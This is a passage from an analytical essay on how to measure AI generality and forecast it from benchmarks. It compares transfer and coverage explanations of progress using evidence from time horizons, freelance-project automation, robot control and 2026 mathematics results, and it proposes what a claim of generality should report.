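where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent when α is 1 and 88 per cent when α is 2. Krumdick and colleagues gave each model a general ability and three further abilities, and let each question draw on the further ones to a different extent.

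They used results from 55 models to estimate the properties of the questions, then tested the other 10 models. A program used each model's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. After 16 questions, its predictions for 112 tasks that the model had not yet attempted were wrong by less than 7 percentage points on average. When the program also favoured questions with short answers, it reached this accuracy with 22,000 tokens (fragments of text) instead of 141,000.

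This saves a lot of testing for anyone who evaluates many models, but the method can predict a new model's results only on tasks that other models have already tried. The program estimated how hard the questions in the 112 tasks were from the answers the other 55 models had given.

Krumdick and colleagues also chose the unseen tasks at random, and many of the 163 tasks are closely related, such as different subjects in the same multiple-choice exam. A model's score in philosophy may well predict its score in world religions without predicting much about how well it repairs software. The researchers left reasoning models out of the main analysis, though a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

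Kearns found further evidence that such predictions don't depend on size alone. He estimated each model's abilities from 18 of the task types and used those estimates to predict the best scores on the 19th. The average squared error was 1.16 on a transformed scale, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone.

Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic, meaning that they imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Zhu asked whether these measure anything that the academic ones don't. Zhu wrote down two tests in advance, and their results supported opposite conclusions.

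The structural test checked for a separate economic factor after adjusting for release date. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so the test found no sign that the economic benchmarks measured anything distinct. The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation in those scores, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small, but its confidence interval excluded zero, so by this test the benchmarks measured more than one thing.

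These answers are compatible because parallel analysis detects a second dimension only if it is large enough to stand out from chance among 96 entries, and a smaller dimension can still improve a prediction slightly. But the improvement was no greater for the economic benchmarks than for the others, so it doesn't show that economic work requires a special ability. The improvement also depended on the method. Linear models predicted better with three factors, while models based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, predicted better with the simple average.

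When Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four would be a sharper test. A tester could run such a test on any domain:

1. Choose the domain before looking at the scores, and set aside every benchmark that belongs to it.
2. Set aside some models too, including all the variants of any base model among them.
3. With the remaining models, extract the factor from the remaining benchmarks and work out how it relates to scores in the chosen domain.
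4. Use that relation to predict how the models set aside in step 2 will score in the domain.
5. Compare the errors with those of predictions from size or release date alone, and with simply guessing the average score of the other models.

In Zhu's case, this would mean predicting the four economic benchmarks from the other eight. If those eight still explained about 77 per cent of the variation, a buyer could largely rely on academic scores. If the figure fell to 40 per cent, much of the earlier predictive accuracy must have come from the other economic benchmarks.

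Even a very good result on this test would not show transfer. The five bundles of separate programs would pass easily, because their coding scores can be predicted from their translation and chess scores. That prediction works only while companies keep spending evenly on all three programs. If a sixth company built excellent programs for translation and chess but none for coding, the factor would predict a coding score of over 80, when the true score would be zero. A buyer who relies on a general factor is therefore assuming that the next developer will train its models much as earlier developers did.

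### Summarising an uneven profile

A general factor describes a group of models, but a buyer or regulator usually wants to describe a single model. The most common way to summarise one model's scores is to take their mean, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for their AGI score. A mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, which is reasonable if the domains correspond to separate jobs. For example, if half of a company's requests are for translation and half are for coding, a system that succeeds at 100 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other will satisfy 60 per cent of requests, the same as a system that succeeds at 60 per cent of each.

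The two systems differ when a job needs both skills. If success at one skill is independent of success at the other, the even system will complete 36 per cent of such jobs (0.6 × 0.6) and the uneven one 20 per cent (1.0 × 0.2).

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter summary that penalises unevenness. It uses a family of means:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

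where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, the lowest scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores), and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single poor score can drag down a long way. Fourati calculates *M*(*p*) for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| Scores in two domains | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
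|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 and 20 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 45 |

When applied to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, the measure lowers GPT-4's result from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. Much of this fall comes from how it treats zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would make its geometric and harmonic means zero too, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.0001 per cent. Replacing them with 1 per cent would raise GPT-5's result from 24 to about 36. No memory test could distinguish 0.0001 per cent from 1 per cent, so about a third of GPT-5's fall depends on an arbitrary choice.

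Fourati defends the measure by noting that its values are close to the same models' scores on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as GPT-5's 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the scores are percentages of different things and the comparison involves only two models. The case would be more convincing if, across many models, the measure were better than the ordinary mean at predicting success in jobs that need several abilities.

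Another approach separates how capable a system is from how general it is. It requires a difficulty for every task. The tester plots the share of tasks that the system solves at each level of difficulty, and defines capability *C* as the area under this curve. If *D* is the average difficulty of the successes that make up that area, then

spread = √(*C* × (2*D* − *C*))

generality = 1 ÷ spread

A system is fully general in this sense if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three systems each have a capability of 5.

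| Tasks solved | *C* | *D* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| All up to 4, half from 4 to 6, none beyond | 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the tasks are spread evenly over the levels of difficulty, all three systems have a mean score of 50 per cent. The first is predictable, because a user can tell from a task's difficulty whether the system will solve it. The third fails half of the easiest tasks, perhaps because it lacks ability in a whole domain, and solves half of the hardest. Unlike a general factor, this measure needs only one system's results. It also allows a weak system to be very general, such as a simple assistant that reliably does every easy task.

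How general a model looks then depends on how the tester measures difficulty. If the tester ranks tasks by how many people fail them, a model that proves theorems but miscounts objects in a picture will look much less general than a person. Ranking tasks by how often the model itself fails them would make any model look general. A scale based on features of the tasks, such as the number of steps in a solution, avoids this circularity, but a step that is easy for a person may be hard for a model.

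The choice of summary score also affects rankings, mostly at the top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90 per cent of the models in the top 1 per cent stayed in the top 10 per cent, but only one model stayed in the top 1 per cent. Someone choosing between the best few models therefore learns more from their scores in the domains relevant to the job than from any single number.

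## Forecasting from a measure of generality

Someone planning for the models of 2028 can't test them yet, so they have to predict from scores in some domains how well later systems will do in others. The forecast depends on where past progress came from. On the transfer view, learning in some domains improves performance in others, so gains on today's benchmarks should also appear in domains that nobody has tested. On the coverage view, models improve mainly where developers have supplied data and training, so progress in a new domain should depend mainly on data and training for that domain.

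### Twenty domains, fifteen of them trained

Suppose a model scores 40 per cent in each of 20 domains. Over the next year its developer trains it in 15 of them, and its scores there rise to 70 per cent. If direct training would have raised the other five by the same 30 points, the forecast for each of those five is

40 + *r* × 30

where *r* is the transfer ratio, the share of the gain from direct training that training elsewhere provides. A pure transfer view sets *r* at 1 and a pure coverage view sets it at 0. The table adds a mixture with a ratio of 0.25. The last column assumes that the developer then trains the model in the remaining domains one at a time, that a gain of 30 points takes six months, and that smaller gains take proportionally less.

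| View | Each of the five after a year | Average of all 20 | Further time until all five reach 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (*r* = 1) | 70 | 70 | None |
| Mixture (*r* = 0.25) | 47.5 | 64.4 | 22.5 months |
| Coverage (*r* = 0) | 40 | 62.5 | 30 months |

The mixture and the coverage view differ by 7.5 points in the untrained domains but by less than 2 points in the overall average. It is hard to tell them apart using only the average.

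Even with an average ratio of 0.25, the untrained domains might not all reach 47.5. One that closely resembles the training might reach 70, another 47.5, and the other three might stay at 40. Gains were similarly uneven in the experiments that trained models in one domain and tested them in another, so a forecaster needs a ratio for each domain, or at least a reason to think that the domain shares methods with the trained ones.

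The five domains must also be untrained. If the developer added a lot of general web text to the training data during the year, that text may have included a good deal about them, and a rise in their scores would then be partly due to this unplanned coverage.

### Who expects transfer and who expects coverage

OpenAI made a large bet on transfer in November 2026 when it disbanded its separate robotics team (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). According to *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (Radar Digital, 2026), the company had found that GPT-6 Astra and its other advanced models could do robot tasks without purpose-built systems. Chong Zhang, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, similarly told Williams (2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*) that it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning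 and movement.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, pointed out that robotics companies working in factories collect data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*).

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the coverage argument to AI timelines in a December 2025 essay. He observed that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. This is a good reason to doubt that the models of 2025 transferred as well as people do. But the training could be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job, because a company might pay to teach Excel now to sell a better product in the years before models can learn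 it themselves.

Weak transfer doesn't necessarily mean slow progress either. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a company that trains its models for coding and AI research before anything else. Once it has automated coding, it can quickly produce training environments for the skills that its next model lacks. On this account, coding skill doesn't have to transfer to law or accounting, because AI researchers can build the training for those fields.

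In the example above, covering a domain took six months. If five of those months are spent on research and one on collecting data in the world, automation that makes the research ten times as fast cuts the total to 1.5 months. The developer could then cover all five domains in 7.5 months with no transfer at all, compared with 22.5 months under the mixture without automation.

The saving depends on how much of the six months automation can shorten. If a domain needs a year of patients' outcomes or factory records, faster research will not help much. The argument also relies on transfer at one point, since a model that is good at AI research has to design training and tests for fields that AI research doesn't usually cover. Still, Patel's argument needs poor generalisation to imply long timelines, and this argument shows that it doesn't have to.

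Robots are a small example of fast coverage. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges said he had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. Robots did them with vision alone after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible, although the robots were learning one task at a time.

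### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. METR first measured horizons on software and research tasks, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other domains using nine existing benchmarks. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the method assumes that

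chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × log₂(*t* ÷ *h*)))

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical β of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes has a 50 per cent chance on a 100-minute task, 35 per cent on a 200-minute task and 77 per cent on a 25-minute task.

In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, competition mathematics and programming, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, such as clicking through programs and web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. With a horizon 50 times shorter and a doubling time of four months, computer use was 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years. Self-driving horizons were growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

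The transfer view predicts similar growth rates in many domains. METR suggested that even in domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. But steady spending on training in every domain would also produce similar rates, as it did for the five imaginary companies that sold unrelated programs as one system. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Its data barely cover the main skills of managers and nurses.

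The slow progress in self-driving is weaker evidence for coverage than it seems, because the figures come from Tesla's driving software, not from the language models in the other domains. They don't show whether a language model's progress in mathematics would help it drive.

Computer use has since improved a great deal. *Where is my ten minute AGI*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a time when the best systems scored a little over 40 per cent on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that typically took people less than two minutes. People scored about 73 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6 per cent on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. A forecaster who had extended METR's trend would have been right to expect rapid progress. But computer use is also one of the skills for which Patel saw companies buying training environments, so we can't infer from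 its progress whether systems would have caught up in a domain they weren't trained on.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains its current results, still reports similar exponential trends in different domains but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An eight-hour horizon refers to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in eight hours. Experienced staff who know the project would do more in that time.

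The trends are also less precise than a smooth curve suggests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks would take a person between one and four hours, the range through which the best models' horizons moved in 2025. One more success raises the success rate on these tasks by 7 percentage points, so a developer could noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon by preparing it for a few of them.

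### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects that clients have already paid someone to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and a project counts as automated if the AI's work is at least as good. Three evaluators vote on each result, and Scale Labs, which helped create the index, reports 94.4 per cent agreement.

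The best agent automated 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* from Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. If every project counts equally, the number automated rose from 6 to about 99 in just over a year.

This is better evidence of broad competence than any set of exam questions, because each project requires a finished product that someone would pay for. Memorised answers also can't easily explain it, since an agent has to produce a whole building design or animation. The rise could still have come from either transfer or coverage.

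Through transfer, a moderate improvement in some shared skill, such as checking one's own work, could cause a large rise in the completion rate for every kind of project at once. If a project has ten steps and a failure at any step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 69 per cent of the time finishes about 2.4 per cent of projects. At 83 per cent per step it finishes about 16 per cent, and at 91.5 per cent about 41 per cent.

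Coverage could produce the same total if developers trained their models on the main design and animation programs, one after another. Separate results for each kind of work would help distinguish these explanations, since an improvement in a shared skill should appear even in the rarer kinds. But 240 projects in 23 kinds is only about ten of each. If an agent's true success rate on one kind is 40 per cent, its score on ten projects will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, so the index would have to be much larger to distinguish the explanations reliably.

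AI could score high on the index without being able to take over whole jobs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go with real usefulness, but note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Many jobs are largely about finding out what the client wants or dealing with other people, and the index measures little of this.

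Anthropic's comparison also lists GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent, two months after the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people evidently didn't enable it to complete most freelance projects. The games last minutes and give immediate feedback, while the projects require many hours of professional work and a final product that satisfies a client. A forecaster should therefore not expect similar scores on the two.

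### Language models that control robots

Robots offer a more demanding test of transfer, because language models learned mainly from text and images, not from moving a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details such as the melody to play on a toy piano.

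GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra always succeeded at playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

The tasks the models succeeded at had much in common with their training, so the transfer from text to a moving robot was less far than it looks. The models worked through harnesses made for coding and could write programs to control the robot. Working out a sum or a checkmate also resembles tasks in their training. There was a similar overlap in the reading programme that improved children's mathematics, because the mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems.

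Measured transfer also depends on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly and do better when they supervise a trained controller. The controller then supplies part of the skill, so a tester who credits all of it to the language model will overestimate transfer.

A study by the chipmaker Nvidia in October 2026 partly separates the model's contribution from that of its harness. According to 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8 per cent of simulated tasks involving moving objects when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at 66.3 per cent when it generated the robot's actions directly. Even without Codex, Astra outperformed the best specialised robot model, which scored 51.0 per cent.

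Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which tracks many robot benchmarks, found a sudden improvement after the new general models appeared. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Two language models now lead its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Such a jump on several benchmarks at once fits the transfer view well, since the new models were general systems and specialised ones had been improving slowly.

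However, OpenAI may have trained its models on robot data. According to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company had a San Francisco laboratory where about 100 people collected such data in three shifts. If OpenAI trained Astra on some of this data, part of the improvement came from coverage. OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing whether it did so.

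Playground projects that within a year, if the recent pace continues, the best system will finish 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading test of real robots. That forecast relies on three months of rapid progress, which may have been a single jump. The dishwasher and laundry results are also a reason for caution, because when every system scores near zero, there is no trend to extend. Speed is another obstacle, as Williams reported in October that Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement.

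### The mathematics of 2026

Memorisation can't explain an answer that nobody had found before. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results covered most broad areas of mathematics and that 42 per cent of them came with complete computer-checked proofs. Almost all of the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

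On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

A new solution can still rely on an existing method. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer had often used a technique from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time, to replace one kind of geometric object with another. OpenAI's model used the technique, and two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

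The technique was in published papers, but the model had to recognise that it applied to problems that looked quite different. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to make this kind of connection without a hint. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, and prompts can contain hints, so the model may not always have made such connections unaided. But no prompt could have contained a solution that nobody knew, and helpful hints are unlikely to explain hundreds of results in many areas. The results are therefore strong evidence of transfer within mathematics.

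The 2026 results in mathematics are much weaker evidence about other subjects. Developers have trained models heavily on mathematics, partly because a program can check many answers and proofs, whereas no program can check whether a management decision is good. This training could make a model better at mathematics than any mathematician but improve it little at nursing. The coverage view is therefore compatible with everything that happened in mathematics in 2026.

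Someone with the full list of 4,000 problems could test how far the transfer extends within mathematics by estimating how much training material exists for each area, adjusting for problem difficulty, and comparing success rates across areas. If the model did about as well in areas with few papers and no computer-checked proofs as in well-documented ones, it would not have needed direct coverage of each area.

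### What a claim of generality should report

To calculate *r* for any of these results, a forecaster would need to know which domains the training left out. Without that information, the evidence supports transfer between tasks that share methods, and gives much less guidance on domains that need skills of their own. A published claim of generality would be more useful for forecasting if it reported the following:

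1. **The claim.** Which of the three kinds of generality it concerns, over what range of tasks, and compared with whom.
2. **The system.** The model, harness, tools, number of attempts and cost.
3. **The training.** Whether the developer trained for each tested domain, and how it searched for semantic duplicates.
4. **The scores.** A separate result for each domain, including the worst.
5. **The transfer.** Scores in at least one domain that the developer left out, beside those of a copy trained in it.
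6. **The forecast.** Predicted scores in named domains that nobody has tested yet, with a date.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a slogan that Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The table compares the launch claims with the list.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Claim | The slogan doesn't define AGI. The announcement calls the model state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, which compares it with other models and not with people |
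| System | The headline score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 used OpenAI's own memory features. With the standard harness, the score was 62.7 |
| Training | The system card has a section on data and training that runs to about a page |
| Scores | Separate results, such as 98 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 100 per cent on a cybersecurity test and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 |
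| Transfer | The headline results don't identify any domain as left out of training |
| Forecast | None among the headline claims |

The announcement does well on the fourth item. Its scores are good evidence for the first kind of generality, competence in many domains, but only for the domains it lists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes one page to training, which leaves little room to describe what the model had practised in each domain, so a reader can't tell how much of that competence would extend to other domains.

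It soon proved hard to forecast from these scores. A reader who took "professional work" to include most freelance projects would have expected far more than the 21 per cent that Anthropic later reported on the Remote Labor Index. Astra's ability to control robots, which surprised roboticists within weeks, would have been missed by anyone who assumed the model could do only what the announcement listed. OpenAI could have tested its understanding of the model by predicting both results before the launch and publishing the predictions with the scores.
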